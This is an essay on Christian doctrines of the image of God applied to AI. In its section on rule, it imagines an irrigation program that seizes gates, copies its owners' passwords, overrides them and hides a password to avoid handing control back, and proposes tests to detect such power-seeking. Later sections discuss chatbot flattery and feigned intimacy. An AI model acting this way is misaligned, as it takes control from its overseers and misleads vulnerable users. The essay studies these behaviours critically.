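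Her joke points to a real difficulty. If mistakes in arithmetic result from sin, a pocket calculator is free of one effect of sin without God's grace. Clark could reply that engineers built the calculator from the rules of arithmetic, not from a person doing sums, so it imitates correct reasoning rather than human reasoning. The same reply covers symbolic AI, which Herzfeld pairs with this reading, as long as its programmers wrote sound rules. It partly covers recent language models too, since a program checks their answers when they practise mathematics. A fair test needs a machine that learned to reason from human writing without having its answers checked.

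If such a machine reasoned well where most people go wrong, that would count against the claim that a copy of human reason inherits its corruption. A single success would not settle the matter, because Reformed theologians do not say that every human inference is false. The Swiss Reformed theologian Emil Brunner made the claim more precise. He thought that sin disturbs reasoning more as the subject comes closer to a person's relations with God and with other people, so it hardly affects mathematics and does the most damage in theology and ethics. On his view, unlike Clark's, arithmetic is the wrong place to look for the corruption. If a model inherits it, the model should make more errors about history than about arithmetic, and more still about who is to blame for what. If the errors followed no such pattern, Brunner's version could not be extended to machines.

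### If desire misleads a sound mind

Augustine's account supports a more hopeful expectation. If people judge badly mainly because they want something, a machine that can reason and wants nothing might judge better than they do. A judge who owns shares in a company should not hear a case against it, but a machine has no investments or reputation to protect, and it does not get tired. Herzfeld's remark about arithmetic fits this expectation better than it fits Clark's view, since nobody expects a calculator to skew a total in its own favour.

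But Augustine includes will in the image, and he says that the will puts memory and understanding to use. A machine with no will therefore has no use for its knowledge until somebody gives it a purpose, and that purpose reflects what the person loves. Such a machine is not a human mind with the bad part removed, because the landlord's wish for more rent can still direct it.

A language model is also a poor example of reason without appetite, because it can learn errors caused by people's desires without having had those desires itself. Reinforcement learning makes the case even less clear, since a system that has learned to get rewards may behave much as if it wanted them.

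A comparison could help separate this view from the Reformed one. Suppose a man borrows his sister's car, scratches it and says nothing. One user tells a model this story as one about strangers and asks whether the man did wrong. Another tells it as something he did himself. If judgement is sound but desire misleads it, the model should answer correctly about the strangers and err only when the user wants a particular answer. If reasoning itself is corrupt, the answer about the strangers should be unreliable too.

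A model that made excuses for strangers as readily as for its users would therefore count against the hopeful expectation. A stronger counterexample would be a model that showed no sign of wanting anything and was trained on carefully corrected material, but still reasoned its way to excuses. Neither its own desires nor anyone else's would then explain the fault.

### If sin comes from anxious freedom

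Niebuhr set out his account of sin in lectures at the University of Edinburgh between 1938 and 1940, which became *The Nature and Destiny of Man*. Edwards (2002) notes in *Our robots, ourselves*, a review of Herzfeld's book, that Niebuhr is her theological example of the substantive reading. He is an unusual example because he did not think that reason as such makes people human. According to Providence's *Reinhold Niebuhr and the First Image* (2021), he saw the human being as a compound of spirit and nature. He placed the image in self-transcendence, the ability to consider one's own life from outside. In a passage that Time's *Faith for a Lenten Age* quotes, he calls man a child of nature, driven by its impulses and limited to a short life, but also a spirit who stands outside nature, himself and even his reason.

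Neither finitude nor freedom is evil. People are finite because God made them so, and Religion Online's *Existential Anthropology*, a study of Niebuhr, stresses that he did not regard finitude as the source of evil. The trouble comes from being both finite and free. A cow will die but presumably does not worry about it, whereas a person can foresee death, failure and the loss of everything he has, and can do little about most of it. Niebuhr calls the resulting anxiety "the internal precondition of sin". It is not yet sin, because a person might respond to it by trusting God.

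People usually try to secure themselves by their own power instead, which is pride, and they often do it at someone else's expense. In Niebuhr's account, as Religion Online's *Man the Sinner* explains, the devil also tempts people to reject the place God has given them, and once they stop depending on God, their anxiety has no limit. Niebuhr did not separate these stages sharply. He also thought that people disguise their pride by defending their own interests in the name of justice, civilisation or God.

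On these premises, a machine without self-transcendence cannot be proud. It cannot step back from its own existence and worry about it, so it has no reason to make itself secure as people do. It can still write proud sentences, because proud people have written so many. If a model learned history only from the official histories of one empire, it would write that the conquered peoples were grateful, and the pride in that claim would be the historians'. On this view, a model that wrote that it was afraid of being switched off would also be repeating something from human stories.

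If a machine only repeats the pride in its training text, retraining it on histories written by conquered peoples should make it boast on their behalf or stop boasting. If the same boasting survived every change in the training text and in what people rewarded, that would be evidence against mere repetition. Self-protection would be weaker evidence, because staying switched on helps a machine finish any task. Defending its own importance when it had nothing to gain would be stronger evidence.

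Even then, Niebuhr's followers could decide that the machine had acquired self-transcendence after all. They would have to give up the prediction and change their minds about machines, but they could keep everything he said about sin.

### Objections to the substantive reading

Herzfeld reports that critics of this reading say it almost inevitably leads to dualism, the separation of mind from body. Aquinas says that the image is in the mind only and that the body bears a trace. If so, a program without a body may lack nothing that matters, which is also what people assume when they hope to upload their minds to a computer. Herzfeld rejects that hope in her book, where she treats "self-transcending mind and finite creaturely being" as inseparable. Niebuhr avoids the objection because he includes the limits of the body in his account of sin. Aquinas has only a partial reply. He says that people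 resemble God more than angels do in one respect, because the soul is present in the whole body as God is present in the whole world, but that this counts towards the image only because people have intellects.

Another complaint is that the reading is static, because it treats the image as something a person has regardless of what the person does. Herzfeld thinks this describes Augustine, whom she sees as interested in the capacities and not in their exercise. Edmund Hill disagrees in *St Augustine on the Trinity*. He says that a catechism Catholics were using in 1958 gave a seriously distorted echo of Augustine when it taught that the soul has three powers: memory, understanding and will. He finds the same distortion in a twelfth-century textbook by Peter Lombard.

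Aquinas had already corrected Lombard. In *Question 93* he places the image chiefly in what the mind does when it knows something, forms a thought of it and comes to love it, and secondarily in the powers that make this possible. Hill seems right about the image at its fullest, while Herzfeld's description fits the minimum that Augustine thinks every sinner keeps.

That minimum matters for people who cannot reason. Aquinas counts them among the images of God by nature, but he also says, following Augustine, that in people without the use of reason the image may be so clouded "as almost to amount to nothing". *When Time Is of the Essence* (2001), an article on Aquinas, discusses the theologian Fulkerson's charge that definitions of this kind quietly exclude some groups from full humanity. Aquinas gives her some evidence when he says that women have the image in its main sense, as men do, but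 that only men have it in a secondary sense, because "man is the beginning and end of woman". To a modern reader this looks like a rationalisation of men's position, and a model trained on the *Summa* will learn it along with the rest of the text.

A defender's best reply is that the image depends on what someone is, not on how well she performs. Aquinas points out that a sleeping mind keeps the image although it has stopped thinking, and a defender can say the same of someone whose injury prevents her from ever reasoning again. This reply also keeps a clever machine from outranking her, since high test scores measure what a machine can do but don't establish what kind of thing it is. Readers who find talk of natures obscure will not be satisfied and will need some other basis for her standing.

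Russell Moore, writing as editor in chief of Christianity Today, raises a different objection in *An Image of God for an Era of AI*. He argues that intelligence has never belonged only to human beings, citing the crafty serpent in Genesis and Paul's references to the schemes of the devil. Moore thinks it is a mistake to look for a part of the person that bears the image. He says the New Testament defines the image as a "who", Jesus Christ.

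Aquinas would accept the point about intelligence but deny that it counts against his view. He thought that angels bear the image more perfectly than people do because their intellects are more perfect, so the image can consist in reason without being unique to humans. A defender of this view therefore cannot point to intelligence alone as the difference between people and machines. But Aquinas also says that the image is found where a mind turns to God or has a nature that enables it to turn to him, and a machine that reasoned well about everything else would still have to meet that condition.

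Moore's example also bears on the hope for a machine without appetites. Christians have traditionally described the devil as a powerful mind with no body to feed, yet also as the worst sinner. But he has a will, and they have usually said his sin was pride. His case is a warning about intelligence joined to a bad will, but it doesn't show what an intelligence that wanted nothing would do.

### Correcting judgement

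Anyone who agrees with Clark that sin is a malfunctioning of the mind will look for the cure in better knowledge and reasoning. Augustine thought people need more, since the sinners he describes already know how they ought to live. In *On the Trinity (Book XIV)* he says that the image could deform itself but cannot restore itself. He compares forgiveness to pulling a weapon out of a body, after which the wound still has to heal. People heal gradually, by moving their love from passing things to eternal ones with God's help.

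Niebuhr was just as doubtful. Time presents him as questioning the optimistic view that people do evil out of ignorance. His remedy is grace, which, according to Religion Online's *The Triumph of Grace*, gives people both a standard and the strength to live by it. He also thought that people become aware of the evil in themselves only when God confronts them. In *Niebuhr on Revelation*, the theologian Ogden largely agrees with this but complains that the argument "veers off into a self-serving apologetic" for Christianity, the kind of argument Niebuhr was well known for criticizing.

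Correcting a machine's reasoning may take less than correcting a person's. If the machine has no loves to redirect and no pride to give up, its faults of reasoning are only faults of judgement, and correcting its judgement would fully remedy them. Developers can show it sound arguments, grade the steps of its reasoning as well as its answers, and give it cases in which a familiar argument fails.

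Developers can look for rationalisations by swapping the parties in an argument. A model that accepts a landlord's argument that a higher rent will teach his tenants to budget should also accept that a lower rent would teach the landlord to budget. If it accepts only the version that favours landlords, its developers have found a bias and can train against it. People can run the same check on themselves, but a landlord who does so honestly may have to give up the extra rent.

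## If the likeness lies in the task of ruling

Correcting a model's reasoning doesn't settle what the model is for or who decides that. For example, a landlord can still use a model to set rents after it has stopped making excuses for landlords. The functional reading addresses these questions because it finds the image of God in a task, ruling the earth on God's behalf.

### The king and his statue

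In the best-known illustration of this reading, Gerhard von Rad compares humanity to a statue that a king put up in a distant province to show the land was his. His Genesis commentary, in a passage Herzfeld quotes, calls man God's "sovereign emblem" and "really only God's representative". The word "only" matters because a representative, like the statue, does not own the land. Von Rad was extending the work of Johannes Hehn, who argued in 1915 that "image of God" is a royal title, not a description of human nature.

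In *The Liberating Image?*, Middleton (1994) finds royal language throughout the first chapter of Genesis. God creates by decree, and he says "let us make" as a king might say it to his court. Middleton dates the final form of the text to the sixth century BC, when many people from Judah were living in exile in Babylon and would have come across its creation poem, the *Enuma Elish*. In it, the god Marduk kills the goddess Tiamat and builds the world from her body. The gods who fought on her side then complain about their workload, so the victors execute their leader, Kingu, and make human beings from his blood to do the work instead. Middleton argues that this poem and the king's title, image of a god, together taught labourers to serve the gods by serving the king, and that the writer of Genesis answered both by giving everyone the title.

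Middleton admits that scholars disagree about how and when Genesis was written, and says he knows of nobody else who has combined the royal title and the poem in this way. Crouch supports the royal background itself in *Made in the Image of God*, arguing that Genesis 1 keeps traces of an older tradition in which God commissioned the human king as his counterpart in a battle against chaos. If she is right, the writer of Genesis revised a violent tradition.

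How far the revision went matters to Middleton because he models human rule on the non-violent God of Genesis 1. He developed the argument in a 2005 book, also called *The Liberating Image*. According to McKeown's review, the book presents Genesis as an alternative to stories of creation by combat, such as the *Enuma Elish*. Genesis 1:29, where God gives people only plants to eat, supports Middleton's reading, but the verb "subdue" in the previous verse does not, because biblical writers elsewhere use it for conquering land and enslaving people.

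Stephen Webb raises other difficulties in Christianity Today's *In Whose Image?*. He says that the God of Genesis 1 is more like an artisan than a king, and that the priests who probably wrote the chapter would hardly have imagined people sharing God's power. He also complains that Middleton leaves out Christ. That is less true of the 1994 essay, which relies on Jesus's instruction to his disciples to serve one another rather than lord it over people as Gentile rulers do (Mark 10:42–45). Rule as service is easier to defend as a reading of the whole Christian Bible than of Genesis 1:28.

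### The deputy of a deputy

In Herzfeld's pairing, people are God's deputies and machines are people's deputies. If the people who commission an AI system rule badly, then on this reading the system can be expected to show the faults of bad rulers. Neither von Rad nor Herzfeld drew this inference.

The Bible has a list of such faults. When the Israelites ask for a king in 1 Samuel 8, the prophet Samuel warns them that a king will put their sons in his army and their daughters in his kitchens, give their best fields to his officials and take a tenth of their grain, until they are his slaves. This is exploitation and domination, by a government that serves the people closest to the king and pushes others off their land. A machine doing the work of such a king would do these things too, and would probably do them faster.

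People who build machines to escape work also resemble the gods of the *Enuma Elish* more than the God of Genesis. Those gods wanted someone else to do their labour and made the worker from a rebel's blood, much as developers make language models from the writing of sinful people. Middleton does not make this comparison, and it fails at one point because the Babylonian gods made workers who could suffer. If a machine feels nothing, nobody can exploit it, though its owner can still use it to exploit people.

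Von Rad's picture also allows a milder expectation, that an image need not share the faults of the one it represents. A statue of a cruel king is not cruel. It marks his claim to the province, while his soldiers and tax collectors do the harm. Human beings, unlike statues, can disobey the one they represent, as Adam and Eve do in Genesis 3. A machine might resemble either statues or human beings in this respect, and the difference matters a great deal.

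### Grasping at power, or obeying an unjust order

Suppose ten large farms own a valley's irrigation company and ninety smallholders depend on it. The owners commission a program to run the sluice gates and tell it to earn as much money as possible from the water. The large farms earn £3 from each cubic metre by growing almonds, while the smallholders earn £1 by growing vegetables. In a drought there is only enough water for the large farms, so the program gives all of it to them, and the smallholders have to sell up.

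The program has done exactly what its owners asked, so the injustice lies in their order and the program is not at fault. It also doesn't need to resemble the owners in any way, so calling it their image adds little. The doctrine still applies to the owners, who on von Rad's view are themselves deputies and answer to God for what they do with the water.

If the program also took control of gates that nobody gave it, copied the owners' passwords and overrode the owners when they tried to close a gate by hand, it would be behaving as if it wanted power for itself. It would be doing to its makers what Adam and Eve did to God when they reached for a status he had not given them, and it would be the kind of machine McKenzie fears.

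The owners could try to find out which program they have by changing its instructions. If they tell it to give every household enough water before taking income into account, and it does, then the original instruction was at fault. If the smallholders still go without, something else is wrong, though it may just be an old map of who farms which plot.

Seizing gates is harder to interpret, because control helps with almost any order. A program told to share the water fairly would also do better with more gates. To test whether it sought control for its own sake, the owners would have to give it access to gates that could not help, perhaps in a valley whose river never reaches theirs. If it took those too, under many different orders, that would be good evidence that it did. They could also order it to hand back all the gates on 1 October. Handing them back would then be part of the job, so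 a program that hid a password in September would not just be carrying out a harsh order.

Owners who want to dominate the valley complicate this. If technology takes on characteristics of its makers, as Pope Leo XIV holds, their program may seize the neighbours' gates because they told it to or rewarded it for doing so. It would then be both grasping and obedient. The owners would learn more by checking whether it also took power from them. Tests and incidents involving AI agents now provide some evidence of this kind, but a program might also have learned to seize power from texts about people who did.

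Dorobantu thinks people may hand power to AI willingly, because it is convenient and increasingly competent. He borrows terms from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who calls a machine that carries out commands a genie and one that governs with an open-ended mandate a sovereign. The irrigation program starts as a genie. If the owners get tired of writing orders and tell it to run the valley as it thinks best, they have made it a sovereign. They then have no definite order to judge its actions by, and the tests above stop working because they depend on people continuing to decide what they want.

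### The fear of being replaced

Herzfeld's article opens with two warnings. Bill Joy, then chief scientist at Sun Microsystems, wrote in 2000 that self-replicating robots and other new technology might replace humanity as soon as 2030. The roboticist Hans Moravec suggested 2040, and expected robots to push people out of essential roles by doing the work better and more cheaply. Herzfeld traces these fears to defining people by what they accomplish.

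Herzfeld answers with the example of a 93-year-old friend whom she visits. The friend can now do very little, Herzfeld writes, yet she remains intelligent and in the image of God. A machine that did everything the friend used to do would not replace her. The disability theologians whose case Lumbreras summarises make much the same point about people who could never do the work.

A defender of the functional reading could reply that the image is an office, and that people can hold an office without being able to do its work. Henry VI became king of England before he was a year old, and other people governed for him. Middleton's essay leaves room for this reply, since it describes the image as both a status God gives people and a job he calls them to do. Herzfeld's friend would then still bear the image, and a more capable machine would not automatically take over her office, just as a courtier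 did not become king by governing better than Henry. But if someone can hold the office all her life without ever doing the work, it is hard to see why the image should consist in the work.

Herzfeld is right about the fear that a machine could make a person worthless, but other fears of replacement do not depend on any view of the image. A warehouse worker can believe that her worth lies in her friendships and still dread losing her wages to a robot. She may also lose influence. In another Babylonian poem, *Atrahasis*, the gods send a flood to destroy humanity and then go hungry because nobody is left to feed them. Rulers have usually depended on their subjects for food, taxes and soldiers, which gave the subjects some power over them. A ruler whose machines did all the work would have less reason to listen to them. On the functional reading, this is the most serious form of displacement,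 because people would lose their share in ruling as well as their jobs.

### Lynn White's charge and the stewardship reply

In 1967 Lynn White, a historian of medieval technology, argued in the journal *Science* that Christianity bore much of the blame for the environmental crisis. Ancient pagans believed that every tree, spring and hill had its own guardian spirit, which gave them a reason to treat it carefully. Christianity did away with the spirits and, in White's view, taught people in the West that God wanted them to exploit nature for their own ends. *Dominion over nature* (Brennan, 2014) quotes White's warning that the crisis will get worse until people reject the Christian axiom that "nature has no reason for existence save to serve man". White did not want to abandon Christianity altogether, and he proposed Francis of Assisi, who preached to birds, as a patron saint for ecologists.

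If White is right, the same belief should affect what people ask machines to do. An owner who thinks of a forest only as timber will commission a program to maximise timber, with no instructions about the owls that live there.

Defenders of the functional reading answer that White mistook stewardship for ownership. A steward looks after someone else's property and has to account for it. In Genesis 2:15 God puts the man in the garden to till and keep it, and Lumbreras notes that the functional reading has large implications for people as carers of creation. Middleton takes White's charge seriously, as he does the feminist theologian Sallie McFague's complaint that picturing God as a monarch helps to justify men's rule over women. He replies that people have power over their surroundings whatever they believe, so what matters is how they organise and use it.

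The stewardship reply is a good interpretation of Genesis but a weaker answer to White, who was writing about what Christians had done with the text. A better interpretation now does not change that history. Attfield, in *Social History, Religion, and Technology*, supports a different objection, the historian Elspeth Whitney's criticism that White explains too much by a single cause. He is also sympathetic to her view that White and some of his religious critics neglect economics and institutions, though he insists that beliefs matter too. The owners in the valley might have an admirable theology of creation and still give their program the same order, because the bank will take their farms if the almonds fail.

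A machine might also turn out to be a better steward than people are. Dorobantu says this would not be very hard, given what people have done to farm animals and the climate. In his earlier *Cognitive Vulnerability, Artificial Intelligence, and the Image of God in Humans* (2021), he suggested that human-level AI could provide a strong argument against the functional reading, but a year later he defended a revised version of that reading. He draws on the Romanian Orthodox theologian Dumitru Stăniloae, who taught that people have a priestly calling to raise the world up to God. Dorobantu thinks this task makes sense only within a relationship of love between God and human beings, so a machine that managed every forest perfectly would still not be doing the whole job, because it would not love God.

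This keeps a place for human beings, but it borrows from the relational reading to do so. It also doesn't help creatures that people treat badly. A farmer may love God and still keep his pigs in crates too narrow to turn round in, and those pigs would be better off under a machine that let them out.

### Limits on rulers and on what they delegate

Deuteronomy 17:14–20, which Middleton cites, allows Israel a king but limits his power. He may not acquire many horses or wives, or a great deal of silver and gold. He must be an Israelite, and he must write out his own copy of the law and read it every day, so that he does not come to think himself better than his people. These limits apply to good kings as well as bad ones. In the valley, similar limits would guarantee each household some water under a law that the owners cannot change, and give the smallholders seats on the company's board. They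 would work even if the program were perfectly obedient, a case that better engineering cannot fix.

The Bible also allows deputies to have deputies. In Exodus 18 Moses sits from morning until evening settling disputes, and his father-in-law, Jethro, tells him he will wear himself out. He advises Moses to appoint honest judges for the small cases and keep the hard ones. Samuelson (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence*, draws a similar line between AI that helps people rule creation wisely and AI that rules so that people can "shirk the weight of that responsibility". He thinks people are already shirking it in small ways when they use autonomous weapons, foetus screening, employee profiling and facial recognition for criminals. He says users increasingly carry out whatever the machine recommends.

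Samuelson's line is hard to maintain in practice. A manager who has to review two hundred recommendations a day will soon approve all of them, although officially she still makes the decisions. In Middleton's account of idolatry, as Webb reports it, the worst thing about worshipping an idol is that the worshippers give up their own standing as God's representatives. The manager has lost that standing too. To keep it, a manager needs fewer cases, enough time to look at them, and permission to reject recommendations.

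Some of the remedies also conflict. Training a machine to be more obedient is a sensible precaution if it might try to take power, but it also makes the machine more useful to an unjust owner. In 1 Samuel 22, King Saul orders his guards to kill the priests of Nob, whom he suspects of helping his rival David. The guards refuse, so Saul gives the order to a man called Doeg, who kills eighty-five priests. A perfectly obedient machine would, like Doeg, carry out such an order for anyone who controlled it.

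Engineers could build a machine that refuses some orders. Refusing is much less alarming than seizing control, though even a program that stops can ruin a harvest if it is running the irrigation. But somebody still has to choose which orders it refuses, and that may be an unjust owner. It would be safer not to give machines work that a person ought to be able to refuse, such as killing people or taking away their water. When Saul's guards refused to kill the priests of Nob, they did not save the priests, but Saul had to find somebody else who was willing.

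## If the likeness lies in relationship

On the substantive and functional readings, an engineer can look for the likeness in how the machine reasons or in what it does with the power people give it. On Karl Barth's reading, an image lies in relationships, so nobody can find an image of humanity by examining the machine alone. Barth died in 1968, and although Herzfeld has applied his ideas to AI for more than twenty years, most of the specific faults they suggest a chatbot would have are inferences from Barth's premises.

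### An analogy between relationships

As Otto (1992) explains in *The Imago Dei as Familitas*, Barth concluded in volume III/1 of his *Church Dogmatics* that God's words "let us make" in Genesis 1 imply some plurality within God, though he granted that the text does not mention a Trinity. He did not think God was using the plural as a king might, because he found no such usage in the Old Testament. He also denied that God was speaking to a court of angels, since people would then be in the angels' image too. The next verse adds "male and female", which Barth took as the Bible's own explanation of the image. In a passage that Goroncy (2006) quotes in *Barth–Brunner Revisited 4*, he calls it "existence in confrontation", meaning that human beings live facing one another.

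In volume III/2 Barth argues that the likeness between God and human beings is a likeness between two relationships, not between what God is and what they are. God relates to people in something like the way the Father relates to the Son within the Trinity, because God enters into both relationships with the same freedom. In the same way, two is to four as fifty is to a hundred, although two is not much like fifty. Barth called this an analogy of relation. The blog post *Barth and the analogia relationis* (2007) points out that he goes further later in the volume, writing that God exists in relationship and so do the human beings he made. This comes close to the likeness of being that Barth had rejected.

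Barth concluded that people did not lose the image in the Fall, because they had never possessed it. "What man does not possess he can neither bequeath nor forfeit," he writes. He was thinking of Adam's descendants, but the remark applies equally to machines. If people do not possess the image, they cannot pass it on to a program, intact or damaged. McKenzie's idea that depravity passes from the programmer into the machine does not fit Barth's account. For Barth, sin is the refusal of a relationship, and a machine can play a part in a refusal without being sinful itself.

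Herzfeld stresses that Barth means the relationship itself, not the capacity for it. Barth distrusted talk of capacities. In his dispute with Emil Brunner, he imagined a drowning man who is saved by a strong swimmer and then boasts that he had a capacity for rescue because he was a man and not a lump of lead. Goroncy thinks Barth ends up with a capacity anyway. If the image survives whatever people do, it seems to be only their ability to face someone else and respond. An engineer could try to build that ability into a machine, and the likeness would then lie in the machine itself rather than in a relationship. Barth's words support Herzfeld's reading, but he never fully explains how a relationship can survive when one side refuses it.

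### Four marks of a real encounter

Barth, taking Jesus as the standard, also describes what people do when they really meet. Durheim (2011), in *The Human as Encounter*, lists four marks of such a meeting: people look each other in the eye, speak and listen, help each other, and do all this gladly. Suppose a widower talks to a chatbot every evening.

For Barth, people see each other only when each lets the other look back, so watching somebody in secret does not count. The widower tells the chatbot about his wife's last illness. It has no losses of its own to tell him about, and if it writes that it knows how grief feels, it draws on sentences written by people who did know. The company may also keep and study the conversation, and he cannot look back at the company.

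The chatbot does best at speaking and hearing. Its replies are fluent and fit what the widower has said, which may be enough to pass Turing's test. But Barth also requires that each speaker make himself known to the other. If the widower asks how its day went, any answer that describes a day is fiction. He may learn a good deal from it about pensions or roses without anyone telling him about themselves.

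Help has to go both ways. Barth thought it inhuman to refuse other people's help as well as to withhold one's own, and said that he needed their assistance "as a fish needs water". The chatbot can explain a tax form to the widower, but it will never need practical help from him in return. His subscription helps the company only as any customer's money does. He doesn't get to be useful to somebody, which a man who lives alone may miss badly.

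According to Durheim, Barth contrasts gladness with neutrality rather than reluctance. Neutrality here is the position of someone who treats relationships with other people as optional. Barth did not think people are human first and decide afterwards whether to care about anyone. A chatbot writes that it is happy to help partly because raters liked such answers, as Lumbreras suspected of the robot with the sympathetic face. If the chatbot has no stake in anyone, it is neutral in Barth's sense, however warm its replies are.

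A dog has almost the opposite traits. It cannot hold a conversation, but it looks back at the widower, needs its walk, and is plainly glad when he comes home.

Some people also lack these marks. In his Reading Religion review of Herzfeld's latest book, *The Artifice of Intelligence*, Michael Toy mentions disability theologians' complaint that Barth makes relationship depend on eyesight. Herzfeld can answer this, because she takes looking someone in the eye to mean being open with each other, which blind people can be. A newborn and a woman with advanced dementia are harder cases, since neither can speak or help. Barth could say that he is describing how people should treat one another, and that others should still talk to the woman and look after her.

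But Barth's followers then need a reason not to treat a chatbot the same way. Herzfeld's reason is that a machine would need self-consciousness and free will to be a real partner, which brings back the mental properties that Barth wanted to do without. Otto thinks something like this is unavoidable, because any likeness between relationships has to rest on some likeness between the beings in them. Barth's followers could reply that God has called human beings, not machines, to be his partners. That is consistent, but it will convince only people who already believe it.

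### Between the maker, the machine and the user

Suppose two neighbours use the same chatbot. One practises Polish with it so that she can talk to her mother-in-law. The other complains to it every night about his wife, whom he has stopped speaking to. An engineer could compare every number in the two copies of the program and find no difference. On Barth's premises, though, something has gone badly wrong in the relationships among the man, his wife, the program and the company that sells it.

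Flattery is the most obvious fault to expect. The company needs the widower to come back, he likes people to agree with him, and the program has learned from people who like that too. When he says that his daughter never visits, the program tells him he deserves better, whereas a friend might ask when he last rang her.

False intimacy is also likely. The chatbot may write that it missed a user, although it does nothing between messages. It also makes no demands on the user, who never has to go out on a wet night to help it or sit through a long story, and who can close it mid-sentence without hurting anyone.

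Some faults will affect people who are not part of the conversation. Suppose the company adds a voice and tests it on its own staff, none of whom has a stammer. The program treats every long pause as the end of a sentence, so it keeps interrupting people who stammer. The designers don't dislike these people, but they never sat down with one of them, so they failed Barth's first mark before the program had any users.

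No theologian has published this list as a set of predictions, though Herzfeld comes closest. According to the episode notes of The UpWords Podcast's *AI, Theology, and What It Means to Be Human* (2026), she considers chatbot relationships inferior to human ones and sees significant risks in using AI for pastoral care and counselling.

### The self curved in on itself

Martin Luther's account of sin helps explain why anyone would want such a companion. In lectures on Paul's letter to the Romans in 1515 and 1516, he described human nature as curved in on itself. He said that sinners enjoy God's gifts for their own sake and even use God to get them, without noticing that they are doing it. He had devout people in mind as well as obvious sinners, since someone can pray every day purely for what he hopes to gain.

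People can treat their friends in the same way. A person who is curved in on himself wants attention and comfort, but other people get tired, disagree with him and want things of their own. A program that gives him close attention and has no wants of its own would suit him. Luther's account therefore gives reason to expect that people will build such programs and others will pay for them.

Applying Luther's description to everybody who talks to a chatbot would be unfair. In Genesis 2, before anyone has sinned, God says that it is not good for the man to be alone, so loneliness is not a symptom of the Fall. A woman who has nursed her mother all day may want half an hour with something she doesn't have to look after. When she does, she is resting. Luther's description fits someone who has come to prefer the program to people because they don't have to do anything for it. It may fit the makers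 better than the users. A company that earns more when its customers are isolated is using its neighbours for its own ends, even if the customers are doing nothing wrong.

### Idols and the people who make them

Herzfeld warns that it is idolatry to substitute something people have made for a relationship with God or with other people. The biblical prophets usually reserved the charge for false worship, but her wider use follows from Barth, who found the image of God in both relationships. She did not think AI was idolatrous in itself. In 2002 she even thought it nobler to want a machine as a partner than to want one that only does people's work, and she left open whether anybody could build such a partner.

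Her view has since hardened. In *The Artifice of Intelligence*, Herzfeld (2023) asks whether people can have authentic relationships with an AI and how its growing presence changes the way they relate to one another. She bases a main chapter on each of Barth's marks, pairing looking with embodiment, speech with communication, help with agency, and gladness with emotion. According to Reading Religion, she concludes that machines cannot give people authentic and fulfilling relationships.

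The body has become more important to Herzfeld's argument. In 2002 she wrote that looking someone in the eye means more than having a body. Her later book ends with the incarnation, the Christian belief that God became a human being in Jesus, and treats bodies as central to full relationship. This counts against a program that exists only as software. But Christians also pray to a God they cannot see, and Barth put that relationship first. Herzfeld therefore needs the incarnation to explain why lacking a body matters so much for software but not for God.

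Toy adds that Herzfeld's verdict on machines is little surprise, because Barth ranked human beings so far above the rest of creation. This is a fair criticism of Herzfeld's answer about authentic relationships. It applies less to her question about how AI affects people's dealings with one another, because a chatbot can come between a father and his daughter whatever theologians decide about its nature.

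Psalm 115 mocks idols of silver and gold, which have mouths but do not speak, eyes but do not see, ears but do not hear, and hands but do not feel. An idol therefore lacks nearly everything that Barth requires for an encounter. One of the programs in Herzfeld's book, which Toy mentions, could tell wolves from dogs only if there was snow, so it too could take in an image without recognizing the animal. According to verse 8, those who make idols become like them, and so do all who trust in them. The Hebrew can also be read as a wish, in which case the psalmist is cursing the makers rather than describing them.

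McKenzie and Driscoll are mainly concerned with faults that pass from people to machines. On the psalmist's view, faults also pass from machines to people. The widower has got used to a listener that never needs him to ask how it is. When his daughter does ring, he talks for twenty minutes and forgets to ask how she is. He is losing the habit of listening and becoming more like the psalmist's idols, which have ears but do not hear. Unlike a silver idol, the program can also change in response to him. If the company then trains the next version on conversations like his, the program will adapt to people who have already adapted to it.

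This might not happen. A shy man could practise on a chatbot and become better company for his daughter. Psychologists could test this by having some volunteers use a companion program for two months while others do without, then counting how often each group asks its friends and relatives about themselves.

### Personhood through other people

Barth's encounters usually involve two parties, whereas ubuntu, an African account of what it is to be human, starts from a whole community. Its best-known saying, in Zulu, is *umuntu ngumuntu ngabantu*, "a person is a person through other people." In *The meaning of being human and the future of humanity*, Mujinga (2026) connects ubuntu with the image of God and argues that AI lacks ubuntu. Ubuntu includes honesty, generosity, compassion and forgiveness, which people acquire and practise by living together. Mujinga says a program can imitate an empathetic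 reply but has no empathy and no share in communal life.

One could object that a language model learned every phrase from a community of millions, so it might seem to be a product of ubuntu if anything is. Mujinga argues that AI cannot replace humanity because of this dependence, but does not consider that it might also count in AI's favour. The best reply is that being a person through others includes owing them something. A villager who learned to farm from her neighbours is expected to be at their harvest and their funerals, but nobody expects this of a language model.

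Ubuntu also changes what one should look for. Someone using Barth's marks would study the widower's conversation with his chatbot, while someone applying ubuntu would ask whether he still goes to funerals. He might have a harmless chat every evening and still drop out of the shared life that makes him a person, and his neighbours would lose something as well.

Mujinga leaves open whether an AI that reflects humanity would bear the image of God or of fallen humanity. The article also reports a warning about ubuntu from the philosopher Mogobe Ramose, who argued that elites used the word in the early 1990s to justify the settlement they were negotiating for the new South Africa. A technology company could do much the same by calling its customers a community.

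### Pannenberg's objection

Barth claimed to begin with God. He thought that people who try to learn what humanity is by observing themselves reason in a circle, because they cannot see themselves from outside. The German theologian Wolfhart Pannenberg replied that Barth had not escaped the circle. In a passage Herzfeld cites, Pannenberg accused Barth of projecting a modern philosophy of "I" and "Thou" onto God. This philosophy resembles that of Martin Buber, a Jewish thinker who distinguished between addressing someone as "Thou" and treating them as an "It".

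There is good evidence for the charge. Durheim says that Barth depended largely on Buber for his "I" and "Thou" language. Buber's philosophy also fits the Trinity badly, because it describes a relation between two persons and the Trinity has three. Herzfeld notes that Barth models the image on the Father and the Son and gives the Spirit little attention. Otto, who defends a relational reading of his own, also criticises the borrowing. If Pannenberg is right, Barth made God into a partner in his own likeness, which is roughly what Herzfeld fears people will do with AI.

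Barth's defenders can say that he based his account on Jesus, who is hardly ever alone in the Gospels and spends most of his time on other people. That supports the four marks as a description of a good human life, but it does not show that the same pattern exists inside God. The objection therefore seriously weakens Barth's claim about the image. It has little effect on what we can learn about the widower's evenings from the marks, since even an atheist could use all four.

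### Whether this reading can predict anything

If the likeness is not in the machine, it is hard to see how anyone could use it to predict what the machine will do. The strict version of the reading also seems false. A company can copy a flattering chatbot onto a computer that nobody has used, and it will flatter the first person who types. The tendency is stored in the chatbot's parameters, even if it took interaction with people to produce it.

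A relational theologian can accept this and make the more modest claim that the tendency came from interactions between people and the program, and that whether it is a fault depends on the interactions the program now has. For example, a readiness to go along with whatever somebody says is useful when a program takes dictation but dangerous when it gives marriage advice.

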